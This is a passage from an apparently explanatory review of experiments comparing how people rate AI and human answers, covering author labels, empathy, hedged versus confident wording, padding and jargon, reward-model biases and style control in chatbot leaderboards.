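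The researchers also had 11 trained assistants, who didn't know who had written each answer, score its wording on 13 features. The largest difference was that the doctors' answers seemed far more hurried (2.42 on a three-point scale, against 1.11 for the chatbot's). The chatbot's answers scored much higher on addressing the person individually, using collaborative language, encouraging follow-up and setting out steps. The gap in reassurance was among the smallest. Confidence was not one of the 13 features. The closest was directive language, which the doctors used more.

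The study's exclusions may have exaggerated the effect of the label. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who couldn't summarise the question, failed an attention check or misremembered the label. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the doctor label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal in size, people who saw the chatbot label were much more likely to be excluded, and those who remembered it may have been the ones who cared most about it. However, this wouldn't explain the much larger effect of the text.

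Patients reacted similarly to messages from a clinic. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Respondents read replies to three messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. A doctor or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, which came with a note naming a human author, a note naming an AI author, or no note.

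Respondents rated the AI's replies higher than the human ones, by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. Naming an AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human, regardless of who wrote the reply. Overall, 78% of respondents were satisfied when the note named an AI and 82% when it named a human. Cavalier and colleagues found no clear difference in how much people minded AI for a routine refill and for a possible cancer, though they had expected people to mind it less for the refill.

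The evidence here is stronger for the effect of the note than for the effect of the text, because each topic had only one AI reply and one human reply. The 0.30 points therefore come from just six texts, and other doctors might have written better ones. The researchers argue that clinics should disclose AI use even though this lowers satisfaction somewhat, because patients have a right to know where their information comes from. They also asked respondents to rank five ways of disclosing it. The most popular, ranked first by a third of respondents, credited the doctor "with the support of automated tools".

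### Why a guessed author is weaker evidence

A study that used no labels produced a much more striking figure. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 licensed mental health clinicians compared pairs of answers to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper, one by the newspaper's own expert and one by a chatbot running on GPT-4. The clinicians rated both answers, guessed who had written each, and said which they preferred. In 93.55% of cases, they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written.

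The raters correctly guessed who wrote an answer 45% of the time, no better than chance. They rated the chatbot's answers slightly higher on average, and clearly higher on two of the three kinds of empathy measured.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Written by AI | Written by expert | Guessed to be AI | Guessed to be expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
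| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret the figures as a bias in favour of expert authorship. But the clinicians guessed who wrote each answer, and they probably based their guesses on how good the answers seemed. A clinician who finds one answer cold and generic may conclude that a machine wrote it, and so attribute the answer they already preferred to the expert. If every clinician reasoned this way, nearly all of them would prefer the supposed expert's answer even if none of them cared who wrote it.

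Random labels rule this out because the quality of an answer can't affect which label a rater sees. The effect sizes also suggest that the clinicians preferred answers they attributed to an expert mostly because better answers led them to guess that an expert wrote them. Those answers scored 1.7 points higher for emotional empathy, whereas the random doctor label in the previous study raised empathy by about 0.3 on a scale of the same length. The comparison isn't precise, because the raters and topics were different. The clinicians' guesses do show that they expected AI to write worse advice than it did.

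### Labels on emotional support

Researchers have tested emotional support more than any other kind of answer, and it is where a human author might be expected to matter most. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received an AI-written response labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They found the response more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had sent it. The effect held for short and long responses and for different language models, and came mainly from responses that emphasised shared feelings and care.

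These participants judged replies to their own problems, whereas Reis and colleagues' participants had to imagine being someone else, but the effect was similar in size. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports an effect of 0.34 standard deviations in the first study. Zhao repeated that study as a class project at Stanford, with a newer model and 272 people in the final analysis, and found an effect of 0.47. The replication is too small to show that the effect has grown, but it gives no sign that better models have made the label unimportant.

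Rubin and colleagues also report that people found a "human" response less empathetic if they suspected that AI had helped write it. This finding has the same weakness as the clinicians' guesses, since a response that seems hollow may make people suspect AI. Zhao found no significant link of this kind.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, question how strong the label effect is. They used 100 pieces of relationship advice, half by people and half by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers had found them the most human. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of four ratings. However, another 288 people could not recall what they had read about the author, so the second experiment repeated the label on every page beside an icon of a person or a robot. The 500 people in that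 experiment rated advice with the human label higher for quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21), but the label had no significant effect on their ratings of two other kinds of empathy.

Festor and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of bias against AI-labelled advice, but their results are closer to those of the other studies than this suggests. They required a p-value below 0.01 for significance, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. Even in the first experiment, people rated the quality of GPT-4's advice at 4.13 under the human label and 3.91 under the AI label, a gap of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. Both experiments are consistent with a small penalty for the AI label that is easy to miss when people barely notice the label. As in the other studies, the text mattered more than the label, since GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality under either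 label.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people chose between two responses to the same personal story, one by GPT-4 and one by a human. Only some of them knew which was which. The human responses came either from the most compassionate writers in a small group or from trained volunteers on a crisis line.

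| GPT-4's average share of choices | Source hidden | True labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| Against selected writers | 68% | 57% |
| Against crisis-line volunteers | 74% | 62% |

With the labels, GPT-4 did 11 or 12 percentage points worse but still beat the humans. Because both labels appeared together and were always true, we can't tell whether people marked GPT-4 down or gave the humans extra credit. AI doesn't always stay ahead with true labels. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people felt more heard by AI responses than by human ones, but equally heard by both when the labels were accurate.

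### Choosing a source before seeing the answer

Outside an experiment, people usually decide whom to ask before they read anything. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a painful or happy event, then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a response that really came from that source. In the first three studies, they picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet rated the AI responses higher.

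The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human responses. In the first two studies, research assistants wrote them, and the AI led by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, carefully selected writers and crisis-line volunteers wrote them, and the lead fell to about 0.2. People also rated only the responses they had chosen to receive. Someone who chooses an AI response for a particular event may be more open to AI at that moment, which could raise the AI's ratings.

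*Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that people value human empathy because it takes the other person time and effort. That may help explain the choice of deck, but it fits the ratings less well, because Wenger and colleagues' participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's responses, even though they knew an AI had written them. Perhaps people expect a human to make an effort and are disappointed when a short reply suggests otherwise.

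*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, describes the same pattern across this research. People rate AI's wording as more empathetic than human wording, but rate it lower when they think an AI wrote it. They also still prefer empathy from a person, sometimes even if they have to wait for it. A win rate from comparing finished texts therefore can't predict whether people would turn to an AI or a person.

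### Doctors and forecasters who use AI

The penalty also affects professionals who merely mention using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults saw an advertisement for a family doctor. One version didn't mention AI, and the others mentioned that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
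|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthy | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathetic | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Would make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every version of the advertisement that mentioned AI scored significantly lower on all four measures than the version that didn't. Software for paperwork seems unlikely to make a doctor less empathetic, so people seem to have been reacting to AI in general. But some may just have found office software an odd thing to advertise. An advertisement that mentioned new office software without AI would have tested this.

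Investors are similarly reluctant to trust AI. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* describes an experiment in which 3,600 people in the US responded to forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They were most likely to believe forecasts credited to human analysts and least likely to believe those credited to AI. Forecasts credited to both fell in between, so adding a human to the AI label raised trust, unlike in Reis and colleagues' medical experiments. Replacing "AI" with "ChatGPT" didn't raise trust, and may have lowered it. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI were more receptive to its forecasts, so the average drop in trust depends on who takes part.

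### Using blind ratings for people who know they are talking to AI

People who see no label seem to assume that a human wrote the answer. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant difference between naming a human author and naming nobody. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4's unlabelled advice scored 4.08 for quality, closer to its score with a human label than with an AI label. A blinded study therefore measures roughly how people would rate an AI answer under a human's name. If a clinic adopts a chatbot because of such a study and tells patients that the answers come from AI, its ratings will probably be somewhat lower than the study found.

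The chatbot would still beat the clinic's doctors only if its lead in the ratings were larger than the effect of the label. The Reddit doctors' answers scored so low that the label couldn't close the gap. An AI might lead careful professionals by only a few tenths of a point, and the label could remove that lead.

The penalty for AI answers may not matter in preference training, because both answers in a pair usually come from AI. If knowing this lowers both rewards equally, each answer's chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't change, so the reward model would learn the same ranking. Many paid raters also know that they are judging a chatbot, as its users do, unlike participants in a blinded comparison with doctors.

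The ranking could change if the AI label lowers ratings of some kinds of answer more than others. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest this happens, since the penalty came mainly from responses that emphasised shared feelings and care. "I know how frightening this is" may comfort someone who imagines a doctor writing it, but seem empty from a chatbot. As an invented example, suppose a warm answer has a reward 0.5 higher than a plain one when raters don't know the source, so it wins 62% of the time. If the AI label lowers the warm answer's reward by 0.7 more than the plain one's, the warm answer would win only 45% of the time among users who know the source. Training a model on the blind ratings would then make it warmer than its users want.

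Something similar could happen with confidence, but none of these experiments varied both the label and how sure the answer sounded. Users might discount a chatbot's "definitely" because they have heard that chatbots make things up, or believe it more readily because they assume the chatbot has looked up the answer. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read a hedged or a confident version of the same answer, labeled as written by either a human or an AI. If people prefer the confident version equally under both labels, blind ratings are a fair guide to what chatbot users would choose.

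The participants in such a study should include people who already use chatbots for advice. Reis et al. and Festor et al. both found that people with more positive attitudes to AI gave higher ratings, and people who choose to ask a chatbot about their health probably mind AI authorship less than the average participant does. Researchers should also report results both for everyone assigned a label and for only those who remembered it. Excluding people who forgot the label can make the groups unequal, but including them makes the label's effect look smaller than it is for someone who has just asked a chatbot a question and knows an AI wrote the answer.

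## Isolating the effect of confidence, length and warmth

Hiding the source of an answer keeps the source from influencing raters, but doesn't show what they liked about the answer. In the Ayers study, the chatbot's answers were longer and warmer than the doctors' and gave more advice, and any of these differences could explain why raters preferred the chatbot's answers.

Statistical adjustment can account only for features that someone has measured. Salinas and colleagues estimated how much length mattered among law answers of similar tone and readability. But longer answers usually make more points, so this estimate would include some of the value of those points. To find out what raters respond to, a researcher has to change a single feature of an answer and keep its claims fixed.

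### One answer in four versions

Here is an invented answer to the question about green mucus, written four ways:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Green mucus doesn't mean that you need antibiotics. It is common in viral colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. See a doctor if you are no better after ten days. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I don't think green mucus means that you need antibiotics. It is common in viral colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. See a doctor if you are no better after ten days. |
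| Boosted | Green mucus definitely doesn't mean that you need antibiotics. It is common in viral colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. See a doctor if you are no better after ten days. |
| Lengthened | Green mucus, if that is what you have, doesn't mean that you need antibiotics. Mucus of this colour is common in viral colds, that is, colds caused by a virus, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. If ten days go by and you find that you are still no better, see a doctor. |

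Raters should compare each altered version with the plain one. If they only compare the boosted version with the hedged one and prefer the boosted one, the researcher can't tell whether they liked "definitely", disliked "I'm not sure", or both.

A warm version could open with "Sorry you're feeling so rough." That adds five words, so the plain version needs a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Here's some information about colds." The researcher also needs the same set of versions for a wrong answer. A separate group should score how confident and how warm each version seems, to check that readers notice the differences.

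### Asking a model to sound cautious or assertive

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied confidence by giving language models hidden instructions about tone. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One instruction was to act as if the topic were unfamiliar and give a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response. Another was to act as an expert and give an authoritative, assertive and persuasive response.

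Paid raters judged 1,500 answers, including some that the models wrote in simple or complex language. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding those in which the model refused the request.

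| Instruction | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The error rate raters reported was a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but only about an eleventh of it for assertive answers. Raters also missed more cases in which an assertive answer misrepresented the request, for example by changing a detail of the article it was summarising.

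Raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Either few did, or raters thought a confident answer didn't need checking. The second explanation would fit Sah and colleagues' finding that people were less likely to pay to check a confident adviser.

The researchers' error rates are rough. The percentages imply that they checked only 48 cautious and 57 assertive answers for the table, and found factual errors in 6 of the cautious ones and 14 of the assertive ones. Chance could easily explain that difference. Raters underestimated the error rate by much more for assertive answers than for cautious ones, which is harder to attribute to chance. The evidence that assertive answers fooled them more than ordinary ones did is weaker.

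A bigger problem with using this experiment to isolate confidence is that the instructions changed what the answers said. Hosking and colleagues print several answers to a question about making sloe gin. With no instruction about tone, a model called Command 52B produced a recipe. With the cautious instruction, it wrote that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. A rater would have had good reason to mark that answer down, whatever they thought of its tone. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

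Answers averaged 3.75 for quality with no instruction, 3.84 with the assertive instruction and 2.95 with the cautious one. Perceived assertiveness rose only slightly with the assertive instruction, from 3.58 to 3.73, but fell to 2.83 with the cautious one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people dislike unsure, unhelpful answers than that they reward extra confidence.

Across all the answers, scores for assertiveness and quality rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that raters may see good answers as more assertive. This is more likely because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people tend to find good answers persuasive.

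Another of their experiments shows that raters' judgement of one quality can affect their judgement of another. The researchers included answers that the same model had written to a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although there was no reason for their facts to be worse. In the same experiment, a factual error lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal did. Raters who had to look for specific errors before scoring an answer overall gave those errors more weight.

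Hosking and colleagues also report what they call preliminary evidence about training. They compared Command 52B with Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF. At the same level of quality, Llama 2's answers seemed more assertive, so RLHF may have raised assertiveness more than it raised quality. But the models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Command had also learned from people's preferences, by a different method, so the comparison included no model without preference training, and it didn't measure overconfidence.

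### Changing only the opening words of a medical answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a much cleaner test in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet, and most also saw answers from an "AI system A". These were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot, chosen so that exactly half were wrong.

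In one group, every AI answer opened with "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, a hedge replaced that word in a random half of the answers. One of these groups saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. A fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
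|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Would want to use the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's confidence in the AI and made them agree with it less often, but raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. People who saw the hedges were also less keen to use the AI. A developer who relied on how keen people were to use the AI would remove the hedges, and users would get more medical questions wrong.

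Impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any of these measures compared with no hedges. In a direct comparison, the two hedged groups differed significantly only in how much people wanted to use the AI, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with significantly fewer of the hedged answers (70.9%) than the unhedged ones (84.7%). So impersonal hedges did affect how people treated an answer, possibly without putting them off the AI.

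One possible reason is that people in the first-person group were more likely to blame the AI's doubts on its limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% in the impersonal group). The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting information. This resembles the distinction in the studies of human advisers between an unsure adviser and an uncertain situation.

People in the first-person group were more accurate even when the AI didn't hedge. They were right on 75.7% of questions where it hedged and 73.6% where it didn't, compared with 63.9% in the group without hedges. These figures come from separate statistical models, so they are only roughly comparable. Seeing an AI sometimes admit doubt may make people more careful with all its answers, an effect that an experiment showing each person a single answer would miss. Or this group may have happened to contain people who were better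 at searching.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was right. In the impersonal group, hedging raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. Half of the answers were wrong, so the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower their accuracy by about nine percentage points. These rough estimates suggest that a chatbot should hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

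### Padding, jargon and flattery

A researcher can add a hedge in a few words, but changing an answer's jargon or wordiness means rewriting all of it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to general questions. It first rewrote each answer to increase one feature, such as length, and then rewrote the result to reduce that feature. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any polish GPT-4o adds when rewriting should have benefited both.

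Paid raters judged 100 pairs for each of four features, with three raters per pair. The table leaves out ties and shows how often the majority chose the version with more of the feature. The reward models were trained on a public collection of preference data.

| Feature increased | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Lists and other structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
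| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower |

People disliked padding and disliked jargon even more. The reward models chose answers with either feature much more often than people did. The researchers tested a fifth feature, vagueness, on questions about language technology. They judged those pairs themselves and chose the vague answer less often than the reward models did.

The reward models' tolerance of jargon may come from their training data. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Answers with jargon are probably more expert in other ways too, so people could have chosen them for their substance. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward the jargon itself. In Schneiders and colleagues' legal study, people preferred ChatGPT's answers, which were harder to read, but they too could have chosen them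 for their substance.

Hosking and colleagues found that answers in complex language scored slightly higher for quality than ordinary ones (3.86 against 3.75), which seems to contradict this. But they asked the models to write new answers as an expert would, which could have improved the content as well as adding long words. Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly reworded existing answers.

Salinas and colleagues' law professors favoured longer answers, and so did Hosking and colleagues' raters, until the answers became repetitive. The simplest explanation for why people favour longer answers but dislike padding is that longer answers usually contain more information. However, the raters who rejected the padding had passed a test for AI rating work and had to justify each choice in writing. Length might more easily impress a user who skims an answer on a phone.

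Sycophancy is the closest of these features to warmth, but it involves agreeing with the user. One question in the experiment was "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and a sycophantic answer would say yes. An answer to someone worried about a lump can be warm without telling them that they are right. The even split on sycophancy is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to kindness in a medical answer.

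### Explanations and sources

Some experiments deliberately add content to an answer. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* describes an experiment with 308 people that varied whether AI answers came with explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources made people rely less on incorrect answers, as did explanations that contradicted themselves.

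People have good reason to want an explanation because it gives them something to check, so preferring answers with explanations wouldn't prove that raters are shallow. But if explanations make wrong answers as persuasive as they make right ones, a model could earn high ratings by justifying wrong answers convincingly. Sources look more promising because they helped people reject wrong answers, although raters who never open the links may reward answers just for including them.

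### How rewriting can go wrong

Even careful rewriting can change the claims. One example from Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthens a sentence about how regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version mentions jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, and says that people "may experience" the benefits. The rewrite was meant to add only length, but it also added information, jargon and a hedge, and a rater could have disliked any of them.

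Researchers can reduce this problem by making small edits by hand, as Kim and colleagues did. For longer rewrites, someone who knows the subject, but not which version the researchers expect people to prefer, should list the claims in both versions and discard pairs whose claims don't match.

Hedges are harder to match, because they differ greatly in strength. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

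| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Most likely" admits some doubt, but people relied on it as often as on "I am sure". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. "I'm not sure" was also among the hedges that chat models wrote most often, so an experiment that uses it tests a realistic hedge, but one that reduces reliance more than most.

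These figures don't show which phrases people like, because someone who ignores an answer that begins "I'm not sure" may still be glad of the warning and rate the answer highly for it.

People can respond differently to two hedges that sound equally unsure. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people received AI advice about moves in a game. Two of the hedged versions seemed about equally unconfident, but with one of them, people accepted wrong moves 13.8 percentage points more often and were much worse at telling good moves from bad ones. Researchers therefore need to record what people do with an answer as well as how confident they think it sounds.

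Extra length may be useful even when it adds no new claim. A repeated warning, for example, could help a worried reader who missed it the first time. To separate the effect of padding from that of content, researchers could compare a short answer with two longer ones of equal length, one padded and one with extra advice. If only the answer with extra advice beats the short one, raters want the advice. If both longer answers beat it by similar margins, raters are responding to length.

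The results of the general experiments may not hold for law or money, where people may expect different amounts of doubt. Only an experiment that uses the same hedges in answers to general questions and to questions about law or money could show whether they hold.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied risk warnings for people who seek health information from chatbots, but it used scripted conversations and showed participants the warnings only once. Its researchers caution that people may respond differently in real conversations, where the answers are unpredictable and tailored to them. Regular users might also learn to ignore a hedge they see in every answer, or come to value one that usually proves justified.

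## Measuring how strong the preference is

Some of the studies report win rates, while others report points on a rating scale or standard deviations, so it is hard to tell which found the strongest preference. Converting the results to a common scale makes them easier to compare, but the conversions rely on assumptions that the data only roughly meet.

### Converting effect sizes to win rates

To convert an effect size d, suppose one group rates an AI's advice, another group rates a human's, and both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width. Now pick one person at random from each group. On average, their ratings differ by d standard deviations. That difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent ratings add up (1 + 1 = 2). So the chance that the AI gets the higher rating is

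P(AI rated higher) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, people trusted the AI more than the human advisers by d = 0.92. Dividing by √2 gives 0.65, and Φ(0.65) is about 74%.

The formula can also convert a win rate to d, as d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(win rate). The law professors in Salinas and colleagues' study chose AI in 75.33% of comparisons, which corresponds to a d of about 0.97. The 78.6% win rate in the Ayers study corresponds to about 1.12. These figures are rougher because the formula assumes two independent ratings, but the same rater saw both answers to each question.

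Schneiders and colleagues' legal study needs a different formula because each person rated both ChatGPT's and the lawyers' answers. Its effect size, d_z, already accounts for how much the gap between those ratings varies from person to person, so we don't divide it by √2. Φ(0.55) gives the share of people who rated ChatGPT higher on average, about 71%, and the replication's d_z of 0.37 gives 64%.

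These percentages aren't comparable with the 74% for the donation experiment. The averages and standard deviations that Schneiders and colleagues report give an ordinary d of about 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second, which convert to win rates of 61% and 57%. The paired figures are higher because people who rated the lawyers highly tended to rate ChatGPT highly too (a correlation of about 0.72 in the first experiment), and comparing each person's own ratings removes differences in how generously people rate. In an extreme case, if everybody rated the AI exactly 0.1 points higher and ratings had a standard deviation of one point, everybody would lean towards the AI, yet d would be only 0.1 and the converted win rate 53%.

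The 71% is based on each person's averages over nine answers from each source, so it isn't a win rate for single answers either. Averaging smoothed out differences between good and bad answers, so ChatGPT would probably have won less often if people had compared one pair at a time.

### The main effects side by side

In the table, "bundle" means the answers differed in several ways at once, and "confidence" means the result concerns how sure the answer sounded.

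| Domain and study | Raters | Source hidden? | What differed | Size | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Ayers and colleagues | Health professionals | Yes | Reddit doctors' answers and ChatGPT's | AI won 78.6% (d about 1.12) | Bundle |
| Law, Salinas and colleagues | Law professors | Yes | Colleagues' quick answers and AI's | AI won 75.3% (d about 0.97) | Bundle |
| Law, Schneiders and colleagues | Lay people | Yes | Lawyers' answers and ChatGPT's | d = 0.41 and 0.24 for AI (61% and 57%) | Bundle |
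| Money, Maier and colleagues | Lay people | No | Chats with lay people and with ChatGPT | d = 0.92 for AI on trust (74%) | Bundle |
| Money, Kapadia and colleagues | Lay people | Yes | Planner's style and AI style, same facts | 0.29 standard deviations for the planner's style on trust (about 60%) | Bundle |
| Health, Reis and colleagues | Lay people | Label varied | Author label only | d = 0.28 for the human label on reliability (58%) | Label |
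| Health, Kim and colleagues | Lay people | No | "I'm not sure" and similar hedges | 0.34 points out of 5 for the unhedged AI (roughly 57% to 62%) | Confidence |
| Health, Kim and colleagues | Lay people | No | "It's not clear" and similar hedges | 0.11 points out of 5 for the hedged AI (could be chance) | Confidence |
| Law, Salinas and colleagues | Law professors | Yes | Tone, with other measured features equal | No clear effect; at most about 54% for the more confident answer | Confidence |
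| Sport, Gaertig and Simmons | Lay people | No, human advisers | Flat prediction and approximate chance | About 83% chose the adviser who gave a chance | Confidence |

The range for Kim and colleagues' first result assumes that ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.3 points. The ratings measured how much people wanted to use the AI. Only half of the AI's answers contained a hedge, so ratings might have fallen further if it had said "I'm not sure" every time.

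Across the bundle results that favour AI, its chance of coming out ahead ranges from 57% to 79%, probably in large part because the studies compared it with different kinds of people. Its largest leads were over Reddit volunteers, professors who had about three minutes per answer, and lay people with no training in giving advice. Its smallest lead was over lawyers writing in their own fields. Kapadia and colleagues' result went the other way, so an AI's usual way of writing doesn't guarantee it an advantage.

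The range for confidence alone is lower and less certain. People may prefer an AI's plain statement to one with a first-person hedge around 60% of the time. An impersonal hedge may make no difference, and the sports results suggest that people could prefer a percentage to a flat claim. None of the confidence results in the table comes from advice about money, and none measures the effect of adding "definitely" to an otherwise unchanged answer. The closest is Hosking and colleagues' test of an instruction to be assertive, which raised quality scores by only 0.09 points out of 5 and also changed what the answers said.

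Small effects also take far more data to detect. A study needs about 30 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 75% from 50% at the usual significance threshold. It needs about 300 if the true rate is 58%, and about 1,200 if it is 54%. Comparisons that share a rater or a question aren't independent, so real studies need more. A study large enough to show that people prefer AI answers can therefore be much too small to show whether confidence is one of the reasons.

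### Adjusting for length and layout

Researchers who already have thousands of comparisons can estimate the effect of a surface feature without running a new experiment, by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ × L)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two sources, L measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length. Fitting can separate the strengths from γ because the same model writes longer answers to some questions than to others. Adding a term for each layout feature accounts for layout in the same way.

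Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which added terms for length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text to the site's ranking formula. The length term divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so an extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

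Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If one unit of each scaled feature is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival would win about 56% of the time, and one that led by the same margin in lists would win about 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers also tend to contain more lists. The apparent effect of any feature therefore depends on which others are in the formula, and the same would be true of confidence.

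Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes people cast during their conversations with a chatbot. Answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative, and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. By comparison, the scores imply that GPT-5 Chat, which ranked first of 13 models, would beat Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked twelfth, about 66% of the time. A large difference in length was therefore associated with at least as big an advantage as the first model had over the twelfth.

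| Ranking | Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |

These are among the larger changes. The top two models on Chatbot Arena kept their places.

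Scale AI also adjusted for how long each answer took to load, and found that users tended to prefer slower answers. Its researchers suggest that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Slower models may also write better answers, which could explain some of the preference.

Arena also tested tone, using an AI model to classify each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The scale measures enthusiasm and friendliness, and the answers come from general chat, where some users ask for jokes and stories, so the result may overstate how much warmth helps in an answer about a tax bill. The very positive answers could also have been better in other ways.

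Arena still uses style control and publishes its rankings for text, images, documents and web search both with and without it. LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, reported that the effects of style had been fairly stable over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has been shown without style control by default since August 2025, because style affects votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added two corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats. One is for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other is for an advantage that models had when a model from the same company had written the previous reply.

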